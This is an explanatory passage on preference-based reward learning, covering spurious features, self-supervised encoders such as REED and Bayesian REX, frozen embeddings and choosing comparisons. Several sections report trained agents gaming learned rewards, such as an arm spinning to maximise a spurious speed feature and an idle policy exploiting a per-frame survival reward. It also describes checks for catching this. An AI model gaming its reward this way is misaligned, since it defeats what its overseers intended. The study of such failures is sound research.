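Freshly drawn noise has no lasting relationship with the reward. A spurious feature is more dangerous because it correlates with the reward in the training data without causing it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right. An agent can learn to run right instead of learning to get the coin, and its behaviour during training looks the same either way.

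*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) shows that reward learning can fail badly even with very small inputs. In its Reacher task, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. The reward model receives 13 numbers per step. The true reward depends on five of them, three for the offset from the tip to the target and two for the motor torques. The other eight, including the joint speeds, are distractors.

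A program labelled all 52,326 possible pairs of 324 trajectories. The team trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train a policy. They did the same for two assistive robots, one that feeds a patient with a spoon and one that scratches an itch.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 97% | 10% | 83% |
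| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The policy made the Reacher arm fold up and spin. In the training data, high-reward states had slightly higher joint speeds on average, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. This did little harm on ordinary trajectories, where speeds stayed moderate. The policy then raised the speed far beyond anything in the data, until speed's contribution to the predicted reward outweighed everything else. The reward model gave the spinning policy an average score of 45, compared with only 3.4 for a policy that reached for the target.

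More labels barely helped. With 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons, the success rates were 4%, 5% and 10%, and the policy's true reward was lowest with the largest set. The 52,326 comparisons all follow from one ranking of 324 trajectories, so together they contain at most about 2,240 bits of information. None of those trajectories shows an arm spinning very fast, so no number of comparisons between them can show that spinning is bad.

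Zhu and colleagues prove that something similar can happen even when the reward is linear and the features are known. They construct a problem with four actions in which the policy that maximises the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many labels there are. Their bound on the error covers only the pairs that people compared. The estimated reward for a rarely compared action can be far too high, and the policy that maximises the estimate will then choose that action. They instead judge each policy by its lowest value under any plausible set of weights, which penalises behaviour that the comparisons cover poorly.

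Tien and colleagues collected all the labels before training the policy, which makes this failure more likely. In the 2017 training loop, a rater would soon see clips of the spinning arm and could reject them. The experiment is strong evidence that accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor test of a reward model, but weaker evidence about how often the full loop fails.

Removing distractors from the Reacher input improved the policy almost in proportion to the number removed. The other two tasks show why a smaller input isn't a general cure:

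- In the feeding task, the misleading input was one that the true reward uses. Nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to reward a lower signed distance, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Removing distractors didn't help.
- Leaving out the inputs that describe the food cut the success rate in the feeding task from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food.
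- In the scratching task, removing distractors, adding labels and enlarging the network all failed. Adding one input, which records whether the robot has made a successful scratch, improved performance drastically.

More labels did help when the goal was simple. In a running task where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, 780 comparisons produced a misleading reward model, while 7,140 or more produced one that roughly agreed with the true reward.

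Labeling mistakes can also depend on the input, for example when people confuse similar-looking clips. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) found in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that a leading method for filtering out wrong labels often did worse on such mistakes than methods with no filter.

### Designed features and raw variables

Removing distractors by hand requires someone who knows which inputs matter. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses language models instead. In its method, EARS, two language models discuss a task description and the list of observation variables, then write a small set of reward features as short programs. EARS then generates pairs of synthetic trajectories by drawing a random total for each feature, collects a preference between the two in each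 pair, and fits a linear reward to those preferences.

In an ablation, the researchers skipped the design stage and used the raw observation variables as the features. Both versions learned from 2,000 labels, which a program generated from a known reward. The scores below are rank correlations between the learned and true rewards over 500 simulated trajectories. A score of 1 means both rewards rank the trajectories in the same order, and 0 means the two rankings have no relationship. Each task has two alternative true rewards.

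| Task | Raw variables | Designed features | Raw variables as features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules, reward 1 | 312 | 0.73 | −0.42 |
| Pandemic rules, reward 2 | 312 | 0.94 | −0.05 |
| Insulin dosing, reward 1 | 96 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Insulin dosing, reward 2 | 96 | 0.71 | 0.07 |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the difference to irrelevant variables. EARS selects for labeling the pairs on which its current reward models disagree most, and with raw variables these pairs tend to differ in something unimportant. A larger input also directly reduces how often each variable is tested. Each pair differs in at most two features, so 2,000 labels test each of 312 variables about 13 times on average, but would test each of six designed features more than 600 times.

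The comparison doesn't isolate input size, however. Both pandemic rewards penalise the size of each change in the lockdown level, which a designed feature can compute but a weighted sum of the current variables can't express. Some of the improvement probably comes from having the right features rather than fewer of them.

### How much of the problem is size?

None of these experiments enlarges the input while keeping everything in it relevant, so they can't measure the effect of size alone. In theory, a larger input needs more labels when it has many independent directions and the labels have to rule out most of them. A good short embedding should reduce the number of labels needed, and redundant pixels add little to it. The proportional growth in the bounds is best read as a warning about learning features from labels alone, not as a prediction for images.

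The worst failures came from what the input contained rather than its size. Tien and colleagues' reward model had 13 inputs and more labels than most human studies collect, and it still rewarded the wrong behaviour. Fixing this requires either comparisons in which the spurious feature and the real goal would lead to different preferences, or an input that omits the spurious feature. An encoder that compresses 28,224 numbers into 64 provides neither by default, and the arm can still learn to spin if those 64 numbers include the speed of its joints.

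## How can an encoder be trained on the agent's own experience?

In the 2017 training loop, people label less than 1% of what the agent does. The unlabelled data still includes information about what the game looks like, what each action does and what tends to happen next. Self-supervised training turns this data into prediction targets, so an encoder can learn useful features before anyone gives a label. Unlike an encoder trained on internet images, this encoder is trained on data from the same game or robot that people will judge.

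### Five training objectives

In each of these objectives, a small extra network makes a prediction from embeddings, and the prediction error trains both the extra network and the encoder. Researchers usually discard the extra network afterwards.

| Objective | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoding | Embedding of one observation | The same observation |
| Inverse dynamics | Embeddings of two consecutive observations | The action between them |
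| Forward dynamics | Embedding of an observation, and the action | The next observation, or its embedding |
| Temporal distance | Embeddings of two observations from the same run | The number of steps between them |
| Contrastive learning | Embeddings of one observation and several candidates | Which candidate really came next |

Suppose the game is a version of Pong with 84-by-84-pixel frames and a 2-by-2-pixel ball. Every point depends on the ball, but it fills only 4 of the 7,056 pixels. A reward model needs information about the ball, and the training objectives differ in whether they lead the encoder to include it in the embedding.

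An autoencoder minimises the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, leaving out a four-pixel white ball on a black background adds 4 to the error, the same as getting every pixel wrong by 2.4% of full brightness. When the background scrolls or flickers, a short embedding therefore reduces the error more by describing the background than by describing the ball. Racah and Chandar (2020) report in *Slot Contrastive Networks* that models that reconstruct still images use much of their capacity on unimportant background and miss small or faint objects. If the background never changes, the decoder can store it in its own weights, and the embedding is more likely to include the ball.

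Inverse dynamics lets the encoder ignore backgrounds, because they don't help to identify the action. Unfortunately, the encoder can also drop the ball, the opponent and the score, because the paddle's two positions are enough to identify the player's action. In a bowling game where the player can put spin on a rolling ball, the encoder would have to keep the ball, since its change of course is the only sign of the action.

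How well forward dynamics works depends on what the model is trained to predict. Predicting the next image gives the ball too little weight, for the same reason autoencoding does. Predicting the change between two images is better because everything that stays still cancels out. The model can also predict the next embedding, which lets the encoder ignore unpredictable flicker. But if the embedding holds only the player's paddle, its next value can be predicted without the ball. The ball becomes useful only if it affects something else in the embedding, such as the score after a miss. In the extreme case, called collapse, the encoder gives every observation the same embedding, so the prediction is always right.

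Training an encoder to predict the temporal distance between two observations favours features that change steadily. An on-screen clock shows the elapsed time directly. A bouncing ball's position is little help over long gaps because the ball keeps returning to the same places, but over a few steps the distance it has travelled is more informative.

Contrastive learning compares a query embedding $q$, computed from one observation, with the embedding $h^+$ of its true neighbour in time and with the embeddings of wrong candidates:

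$$-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(q,h^+)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\mathrm{sim}(q,h_j)/\tau)}$$

The sum runs over all candidates, including the true one. The function sim is usually cosine similarity, and a smaller $\tau$ gives a larger penalty for wrong candidates that score close to the true one. Features that all candidates share don't help identify the true one, so the encoder drops a fixed background. Whether it keeps the ball's position depends on the wrong candidates. If they come from random moments in many games, two paddles with 80 possible heights each give 6,400 combinations, so the paddles alone nearly always identify the right frame out of 256. If all the candidates come from the same second of play, the ball's position is one of the few differences between them.

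*Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark that measures how well embeddings capture the true variables of Atari games. According to *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games* (2023), contrastive methods have done better in such research than generative models, which include autoencoders. That fits the example, although a good average score across many variables doesn't guarantee that an embedding captures any particular one. Bayesian REX, a method for inferring rewards from preferences, trains one encoder on several of these objectives at once, so the encoder can keep information that it would lose if trained on only one of them.

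### An autoencoder trained before the feedback

Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) tested an early system of this kind, *Deep TAMER*, on the Atari game Bowling. A trainer watches the agent play and gives its recent behaviour positive or negative scores in real time, rather than comparing two segments. A network predicts the score for each possible action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction, without planning ahead.

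Each observation consists of the last two frames at 160 by 160 pixels, or 51,200 numbers. Before human training began, the team let a random policy play in simulation and trained an autoencoder to compress these frames into 100 numbers. They then froze the encoder's 76,035 weights, so human feedback trained only the small network on top, which has fewer than 2,000. A 15-minute session typically produced about 1,000 feedback signals, a more reasonable amount for training the small network alone. The software applied each signal to the agent's actions from 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier, because trainers tended to wait until they saw how many bowling pins fell.

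Nine people each trained an agent. On average, the agents passed their trainers' scores after seven minutes and a professional game tester's score after fifteen. Six of the nine agents ended up playing better than their trainers. Several standard deep reinforcement learning methods score only 35 to 70 points out of 270 on this game after days of training. The original TAMER method, which fits a linear model to the raw pixels, learned nothing useful in 15 minutes.

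It is unclear how much of this success comes from the encoder. Deep TAMER also changed the loss, replaced the linear model with a deep one and reused old feedback, and Warnell and colleagues did not run it without the autoencoder. Bowling also suits the method unusually well, since even a random policy sends balls down the lane. In a game with several levels, a random policy might never leave the first, and an encoder frozen at that point would not have been trained on the rest.

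### REED: predicting what happens next

REED avoids that problem by training the encoder throughout. Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022) introduced it in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. One network embeds the observation, another embeds the action, and a third combines the two into a vector of 256 numbers. A linear layer turns this vector into a reward, and a second linear layer uses it to predict the embedding of the next observation. Because a linear layer can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, the shared vector has to contain most of what determines the next observation.

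The method adds two steps to PEBBLE, the off-policy algorithm that rescores its replay buffer:

1. Before each round of labelling, REED trains the shared networks to predict the next embedding, on every step the agent has experienced so far.
2. It copies their weights into the reward model.
3. The reward model then chooses pairs of segments, receives labels and trains on them as usual, which adjusts the shared networks further.

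The prediction loss has two versions. The SimSiam version maximises the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual embeddings, and treats the actual one as a constant during each update. The contrastive version trains the model to pick the true next observation from a batch.

The experiments use B-Pref's simulated tasks, and a program provides the labels. The scores below compare the true reward each agent earns with the true reward earned by an agent trained directly on it. They are averaged over ten runs and over the whole of training, so fast learning raises them.

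| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | REED, SimSiam | REED, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Two-legged walker | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Four-legged robot | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Four-legged robot | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Running robot | 50 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Running robot | 500 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Arm, pressing a button | 2,500 | 0.37 | collapsed | 0.49 |
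| Arm, pressing a button | 10,000 | 0.66 | collapsed | 0.65 |
| Arm, sweeping an object | 2,500 | 0.15 | collapsed | 0.21 |
| Arm, sweeping an object | 10,000 | 0.28 | collapsed | 0.47 |

With 50 labels, the gains on the three locomotion tasks are large. The follow-up, *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024), describes them as the same performance with a tenth of the labels. That is clearly true of the four-legged robot, but the running robot scores 0.70 using REED with 50 labels and 0.86 using PEBBLE with 500. REED also helps when some labels are wrong. On the walker, with 10% of 500 labels reversed, PEBBLE scored 0.61 and the two versions of REED scored 0.71 and 0.81.

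REED's shared vector is more than ten times as long as the data for one step of the running robot, so none of these gains comes from a shorter input. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people judge outcomes more than individual actions. If the embedding places actions with similar outcomes close together, a label for one of them also provides information about the others.

The follow-up tests real compression, using 50-by-50 colour images of 7,500 numbers each. The encoder reduces each image to between 17 and 78 numbers, depending on the robot. Here REED with a tenth of the labels did beat PEBBLE on all the locomotion tasks, in one case by 0.53 to 0.36. Metcalf and colleagues also tried a different extra task, which trained the encoder with altered versions of the same image. On the walker, this helped a lot with 1,000 labels but hardly at all with 50, so the benefit with few labels seems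 to come specifically from predicting dynamics. On several tasks, including the running robot, neither PEBBLE nor REED learned a reasonable policy from images.

#### Where REED did not help

The SimSiam version failed on the robot-arm tasks because the observations hardly differ. Their average cosine similarity is about 0.9, so an encoder can get a nearly perfect score by giving them all the same embedding and ignoring the action. The encoder did not collapse this way on camera images of the same tasks, which are less alike, at 0.7. With these images, the model also had to predict five steps ahead, because so little changes in a single step.

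The contrastive version did not collapse, but its gains on the arm may not come from predicting dynamics. REED requires a reward network that embeds the observation and the action separately, and Metcalf and colleagues tested that network without the prediction task. They conclude that the new design makes no meaningful difference. This is right for locomotion, but for pressing a button with 2,500 labels, the new design alone scored 0.58, compared with 0.49 for full REED and 0.37 for PEBBLE. For sweeping, the scores were 0.33, 0.21 and 0.15. The runs vary a lot, but adding the prediction task appears to have lowered the scores somewhat for both button pressing and sweeping.

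REED also barely improved an on-policy version of the 2017 method, except on the four-legged robot. A slow-learning agent collects repetitive experience, and the encoder can overfit to it.

The follow-up compares REED with three other methods for reducing the number of labels needed, but its numbers for the four-legged robot are unreliable. Its table gives contrastive REED 0.31 with 50 labels, while its abstract and the 2022 results give 0.83. With 500 labels, its figures for the three other methods are identical to the 2022 figures for the on-policy method with and without REED. Over the eight results for other tasks, contrastive REED averages 0.62, compared with 0.52 for SURF, the best of the three alternatives, and 0.45 for PEBBLE. SURF adds automatic labels and altered copies of segments.

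### Frozen encoders that predict the future

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents PREC, a method that uses an encoder similar to REED's. PREC trains the encoder on experience pooled from many users to predict the change from one observation to the next. It then freezes the encoder and fits a few small reward heads, one for each group of users with similar tastes. Wrong labels can't damage the encoder because it never trains on labels.

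Thirty simulated users each rated 50 or 100 segments as good or bad, and the resulting policies received scores from 0 to 1 for how well they satisfied each user. Replacing the pretrained encoder with an ordinary one lowered the average score from 0.77 to 0.64 on a hopping robot, but only from 0.80 to 0.78 on a running one. The drops for two other robots were in between.

One-step prediction covers only immediate consequences. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, train embeddings to predict which observations the agent will reach over the long run. Two networks, $F$ and $B$, satisfy approximately

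$$F(o,a,z)\cdot B(o') \approx \text{discounted future visits to } o'$$

for an agent that starts with action $a$ and then follows the policy labelled $z$. The vector $z$ stands for a task, and pretraining produces a policy for every $z$ without any rewards. Preference labels then only have to find the right $z$, by raising its match with the average $B$ embedding of preferred segments and lowering its match with the others. With the encoder frozen, this is close to fitting a linear reward head with a few hundred weights, and the loss has no poor local minima to get stuck in.

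With 2,000 program-generated labels, the frozen version averaged 533 out of 1,000 on four walker tasks, compared with 254 for the best competing method. On tasks that move a point to a target, it scored 69, compared with 338. Training the networks further on the labels and stored experience raised these scores to 763 and 571, so the general-purpose embedding was not enough by itself. After fine-tuning, the method needed few labels. Using 200 instead of 2,000 lowered the score on the four-legged robot by about 10%.

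### Compressing the rest of the segment

The encoders so far embed single steps. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) also embeds what happens afterwards, because people judge an action partly by how it turned out. Suppose, for example, that a risky action leads to a good state 10% of the time and to a bad state otherwise, while a safe action always leads to a neutral state. In four labelled comparisons, people prefer the good state three times and prefer the neutral state to the bad one once. The risky action is then preferred more often than its odds justify, so a standard per-step model may overestimate its reward.

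The method makes the reward depend on the future, $\hat r(o_t,a_t,z_t)$, where $z_t$ is an embedding of the next several steps. A variational autoencoder produces $z_t$. Its encoder outputs a probability distribution over embeddings, with a penalty for departing from a second distribution, the prior. Here the prior depends only on the current observation and action, so it describes the futures that could follow. The autoencoder is trained on a large unlabelled dataset, and the reward model is then trained on the labels with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

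The policy can't know the future when it acts, so the method averages the reward over $N$ futures drawn from the prior:

$$\hat r(o,a)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat r(o,a,z_i)$$

In the gamble, nine out of ten of these futures are bad, which lowers the risky action's reward. Over 500 runs, the standard model assigned a higher reward to the risky action in almost half, while the new method consistently assigned a higher reward to the safe one. Both predicted every label correctly, so label accuracy again failed to reveal a bad reward.

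On four locomotion datasets with human labels, the method averaged 90, compared with 81 for the Preference Transformer and 78 for a per-step model. The largest gain was on a task where a robot hand turns a pen, using recordings of human operators. The method scored 71, while the other two scored 11 and 14, worse than the 36 reached by simply imitating the preferred segments. Embedding a longer future generally helped up to a point, after which results fluctuated or got worse, probably because long futures are hard to compress accurately.

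These experiments also weaken the earlier case for transformers in locomotion. Gao and colleagues reran the per-step model on the hopping-robot dataset that accounted for most of the Preference Transformer's advantage, and it scored 64, compared with 12 before. They note that choices such as how to normalise the reward can change results significantly.

All of these observations were compact. With images, the autoencoder would have to reconstruct future frames, and a small ball would again contribute almost nothing to the error.

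### Scoring by similarity to preferred segments

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (SARA; Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) trains its segment encoder with a contrastive loss borrowed from self-supervised learning, but it uses the preference labels, so it isn't self-supervised. It splits up the labelled pairs, putting the preferred segments in one set, the rejected ones in another, and ties in both. One transformer turns each segment into a vector. SARA then divides each set into random groups, and a second transformer turns each group into a single vector. Training pulls the vectors of preferred groups together and pushes them away from those of rejected groups. Because the groups keep changing, a few wrongly labelled segments have little influence on the result.

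After training, the encoder turns the whole preferred set into one fixed vector $z^*$. The reward at step $t$ is the cosine similarity between $z^*$ and the embedding of everything the agent has done up to that point, so the method uses no Bradley-Terry model or reward head.

The table gives averages over six datasets of locomotion and kitchen tasks, with 100 to 500 human-labelled pairs each. For the second column, the researchers reversed 20% of the labels that weren't ties.

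| Method | Original labels | 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| SARA | 78 | 78 |
| Preference Transformer | 77 | 67 |
| Preference Transformer, dropping suspect labels | 75 | 71 |
| DPPO, which learns a policy without a reward model | 70 | 55 |

Rajaram and colleagues report that, with reversed labels, SARA improves on these methods by 31% on average. Much of that average comes from DPPO's low scores, and SARA's advantage over the best alternative is about 9%. With the original labels, SARA performs roughly as well as the Preference Transformer, so its main strength is tolerating mistakes in the labels.

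SARA's embedding would encode a small ball if the ball distinguished the preferred segments from the rest. It would also encode any feature that distinguished them by coincidence, and a few hundred labels may not be enough to tell relevant features from coincidental ones. The similarity score is highest for behaviour that resembles the preferred set, so SARA has no clear way to reward a really good attempt if nobody has recorded one yet.

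## What does a fixed embedding make affordable?

A frozen encoder gives an observation the same embedding every time, so a program can compute it once and store it. Fitting the reward head, rescoring old experience and choosing what to ask a person next can then use short vectors instead of images. The stored vectors are valid only while the encoder stays frozen.

In the longest B-Pref schedule, three reward models each rescore stored steps about 100 million times over a run of one million steps. If each model had its own ResNet-18, every camera image would go through an image network 300 times on average. With one shared, frozen ResNet-18, it goes through once. The network produces 512 numbers per image, so for a robot with three cameras, a step takes up 6 kilobytes instead of 450, and a linear reward head scores it with 1,536 multiplications.

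### One sum per segment

A linear reward head allows a further saving. Let $\phi(o_t)$ be the embedding of the observation at step $t$, and let $w$ be the weights of the head. The total reward of a segment $\tau$ with $T$ steps is

$$\hat R(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} w\cdot\phi(o_t)=w\cdot\sum_{t=1}^{T}\phi(o_t)=w\cdot\Phi_\tau$$

The vector $\Phi_\tau$ is the sum of the segment's embeddings and doesn't depend on the weights $w$. Suppose three steps have the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), which add up to (2, 3). With weights of (0.5, −0.1), the rewards are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.4, or 0.7 in total, and the dot product of the weights and (2, 3) is also 0.7. To try other weights, a program needs only the sum, however long the segment is.

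The program can replace a segment's step embeddings with their sum only if the head is linear and the segment's score is a plain sum over its steps. If the head has a hidden layer, or weights some steps more than others as the Preference Transformer does, the program can still store each step's embedding but has to keep them separate.

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) uses stored sums to evaluate a huge number of reward functions. Ordinary training produces one set of weights, but the paper's method, Bayesian REX, draws many samples from the posterior, a probability distribution that favours weights under which the preference labels are likely. The more closely the samples agree on the value of a new piece of behaviour, the more tightly the labels determine that value, given the embedding.

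The sampling procedure is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo:

1. Start from a random weight vector of length one.
2. Change every weight by a small random amount and rescale the vector to length one.
3. Use the Bradley-Terry formula to compute how probable all the labels are under the new weights.
4. Move to the new weights if they make the labels more probable. If they make the labels less probable, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two values, and otherwise keep the old weights.
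5. Record the current weights and return to step 2.

The third step is the expensive one. Let $m$ be the number of recorded trajectories, $T$ the number of steps in each, $N$ the number of samples, $k$ the length of the embedding, and $|R|$ the number of computations in one pass through the whole reward network. If every sample could change any weight in the network, each one would need $mT$ passes. Storing the sums reduces the total, up to constant factors, from

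$$O(mTN|R|)\quad\text{to}\quad O(mT|R|+mkN).$$

With 12 trajectories of 1,000 steps each, an embedding of 64 numbers and 100,000 samples, the first formula requires 1.2 billion passes through the network. The second requires 12,000 passes and about 77 million multiplications. The Bayesian REX encoder for Atari uses about 6 million multiplications per pass, so the 12,000 passes take about 73 billion multiplications. Drawing all 100,000 samples adds only 0.1% to that.

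With 66 preference labels, drawing 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop CPU. Brown and colleagues compare this with standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations and needs more than ten hours on a GPU for a single sample. Most of that gap comes from the Bradley-Terry formula rather than from stored sums, because the formula removes the older method's need to train a policy for every reward function it considers. The five minutes exclude training the encoder on a GPU beforehand and training a policy for 50 million frames afterwards.

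*Reusing Embeddings* (2025) recommends the same approach for research on language models. If researchers train reward models on stored embeddings, they can repeat and compare experiments without GPUs.

### How well Bayesian REX plays Atari

The experiments use 12 demonstrations per game from a partly trained agent. A program ranked them by game score, which gives one label for each of the 66 possible pairs. A ranking of 12 items holds at most 29 bits, far too few to determine 64 weights, so it makes sense to keep many candidate reward functions rather than just one.

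Brown and colleagues trained the encoder on the same 12 demonstrations, using four self-supervised objectives (inverse dynamics, forward dynamics, temporal distance and autoencoding) and a loss for predicting the rankings. They then froze the encoder, drew 200,000 reward samples, and trained one policy on the average of the samples and another on the most probable one. T-REX, an earlier method by some of the same authors, fits one reward network to the rankings. Neither method has access to the game score during policy training.

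| Game | Best demonstration | Bayesian REX, average reward | Bayesian REX, most probable reward | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 |

Bayesian REX did better than T-REX in three games and worse in Enduro and Seaquest, though the Seaquest scores are nearly equal. All its policies beat the best demonstration, though one did so only narrowly. The T-REX scores come from the earlier publication, which rescaled rewards differently before training the policy, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the frozen encoder. The results do show that a linear head on 64 fixed numbers can be good enough to train a policy from images.

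#### Which training objectives mattered

An ablation in the 2020 paper compares encoders trained on the rankings only, on the self-supervised objectives only, and on both. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019), which describes an earlier version of the method, adds a second result for encoders trained only on rankings, using embeddings of 65 numbers. The table shows the better of the two policies in each case, because the 2020 paper's main results and its ablation list the average and most probable rewards in opposite orders.

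| Game | Rankings only, 2019 | Rankings only, 2020 | Self-supervised only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,843 | 4,276 | 180 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 420 | 410 | 367 | 393 |
| Enduro | 570 | 479 | 0 | 488 |
| Seaquest | 967 | 675 | 683 | 735 |
| Space Invaders | 1,440 | 1,482 | 396 | 1,119 |

Self-supervised training alone was not enough in Beam Rider, where it scored 180 and the average demonstration scored 686, or in Enduro, where it scored 0. Either those embeddings left out the information that separates good play from bad, or they encoded it in a form that a linear head could not learn to use from so few labels. In Breakout and Seaquest, the same objectives worked about as well as the rankings.

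The case for combining the two is weaker. Brown and colleagues point out that the combination beat rankings alone in three of five games, but the only large gain was in Beam Rider, where the score rose from 4,276 to 5,870. Two encoders trained only on rankings differed by more than that in the same game, scoring 1,843 and 4,276. In the other four games, the 2019 version did better than the combined encoder. Brown and Niekum had suspected that their embeddings overfitted the rankings, because the predicted returns were not always good at telling better policies from worse ones. These scores do not show whether the extra objectives fixed that.

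### Using disagreement to catch a policy that does nothing

Because the reward is linear, the program can also evaluate a policy under every sampled reward at once. It runs the policy for 100 games, averages the games' summed embeddings into one vector, and takes the dot product of that vector with each sampled $w$. This gives a distribution of predicted returns. A cautious user can look at its 5th percentile, which 95% of the predicted returns exceed, as well as its average.

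Brown and colleagues used this to test for reward exploitation. They had noticed that better policies also survived longer, so a reward function could fit the rankings just by giving a small reward for every frame. A policy that never presses a button would exploit such a reward function in any game where doing nothing keeps the agent alive. In Beam Rider, this policy lasts until the emulator stops the game after 99,994 steps.

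The table compares this policy with policy D, the best of four checkpoints (A to D) from an agent trained on the true score. Doing nothing scores 0 in every game.

| Game | Do nothing, average | Do nothing, 5th percentile | Policy D, average | Policy D, 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 102.5 | −1,557 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Breakout | 41.2 | 1.0 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Enduro | 246 | −32 | 526 | 193 |
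| Seaquest | 2,472 | 843 | 55.8 | 25.3 |
| Space Invaders | 18.8 | 3.8 | 151 | 64 |

In Beam Rider, the average predicted return would lead a user to choose a policy that does nothing over policy D, which scores 2,587 points. The idle policy's predicted reward per step is only about a nineteenth of policy D's, but it survives 34 times as long. The 5th percentile of its predicted return reveals the problem, because some sampled rewards give idle frames a slightly negative value, which adds up to a very large loss over 100,000 steps.

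In Enduro and Space Invaders, the average alone is enough to reject the idle policy. Breakout is less clear because the idle policy's 5th percentile is below policy D's but above policy A's, even though A scores a point or two. The check also wrongly flagged a good policy in Breakout. The policy trained on the most probable reward scored 401 but had a 5th percentile of −370. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so the labels contained no evidence about whether hitting the higher rows of bricks was good. A low 5th percentile therefore indicates unfamiliar behaviour, which can be bad or unusually good.

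In Seaquest, the check failed completely. Doing nothing scored very high under nearly all the sampled rewards, and the idle policy's 5th percentile was more than 30 times that of policy D. Brown and colleagues then added one recording of 3,000 idle steps to the rankings and drew new samples. This lowered the idle policy's 5th percentile from 843 to −578. In Breakout, adding one idle game and one game by the high-scoring policy corrected both mistakes.

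These corrections left the encoder unchanged, so its embeddings must already have distinguished idling from playing, and the original rankings gave no reason to penalise idling. The repair is quick because redrawing the samples takes minutes, but someone has to think of the bad behaviour, or see it, before they can rank it.

The learned reward can misjudge policies even when game length is held fixed. Brown and colleagues compared two policies on the first 2,000 steps of Beam Rider. The policy trained on the Bayesian REX reward scored 649 points, and the one trained on the true score got 2,135. Yet the first policy had the higher 5th percentile under the learned reward, at 38.1 compared with 19.5. Using this pessimistic estimate did not stop the learned reward from overrating the policy trained on it.

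It is also unclear whether samples of the last layer reveal more than simpler methods. An ensemble of five complete T-REX networks predicted a lower average return for a policy that does nothing than for policy A in all five games, including Seaquest. But it also rated some good policies far too low, and in Seaquest the policy trained on its reward scored 0. Dropout on the last layer did not flag the do-nothing policy in three of the five games.

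All of Bayesian REX's samples share one encoder. If the embedding omits something that matters, no sampled reward can account for it, so all the samples can give the same wrong answer. Brown and colleagues say their bounds are safe only if the features are good, the sampling has converged and the preferences are accurate. They leave detecting a missing feature to future work.

### Choosing which segments to compare

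The samples can also help decide what to ask a person. A useful question is one on which the sampled rewards make confident but conflicting predictions. If sample $i$ gives segment A a probability $p_i$ of winning, and $\bar p$ is the average over $M$ samples, the expected information from the answer is

$$H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}H(p_i),$$

where $H$ is the entropy in bits. The earlier example with two candidate reward functions is the case $M=2$, where predictions of 62% and 38% made the answer worth 0.04 bits. With predictions of 95% and 5%, it is worth 0.71 bits.

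A program has to compute this for every candidate pair, and stored embeddings reduce the work. Zhou and Biyik choose from a pool of 150,000 pairs of 50-step segments, using up to 100 sampled reward models. With 100 models and no stored results, each question would require scoring 1.5 billion steps. With a linear head and a stored 64-number difference for each pair, it would require about a billion multiplications, roughly as many as the Bayesian REX encoder uses on 160 observations.

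*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trains an ensemble of several small reward heads on a frozen language model's last-layer embedding of a prompt and response. As in the 2017 experiments, it uses the average of their outputs as the reward and their disagreement to help choose which responses to compare next. Only the heads change as labels arrive, so adding another one takes little extra compute.

Researchers disagree about which comparisons are best. For a linear head, let $x$ be the difference between the two summed embeddings and $p$ the predicted probability that A wins. The Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely an observation pins down the weights, is

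$$p(1-p)\,xx^{\top}.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an even match, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%, so lopsided comparisons add little to the measure. The other factor is larger for pairs whose embeddings differ a lot, especially in directions that earlier comparisons have not covered. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) applies this measure to the last layer of language reward models. The paper recommends spreading comparisons across the embedding space while choosing pairs with moderate reward differences. It also finds that comparing responses to different prompts makes labelling considerably more efficient.

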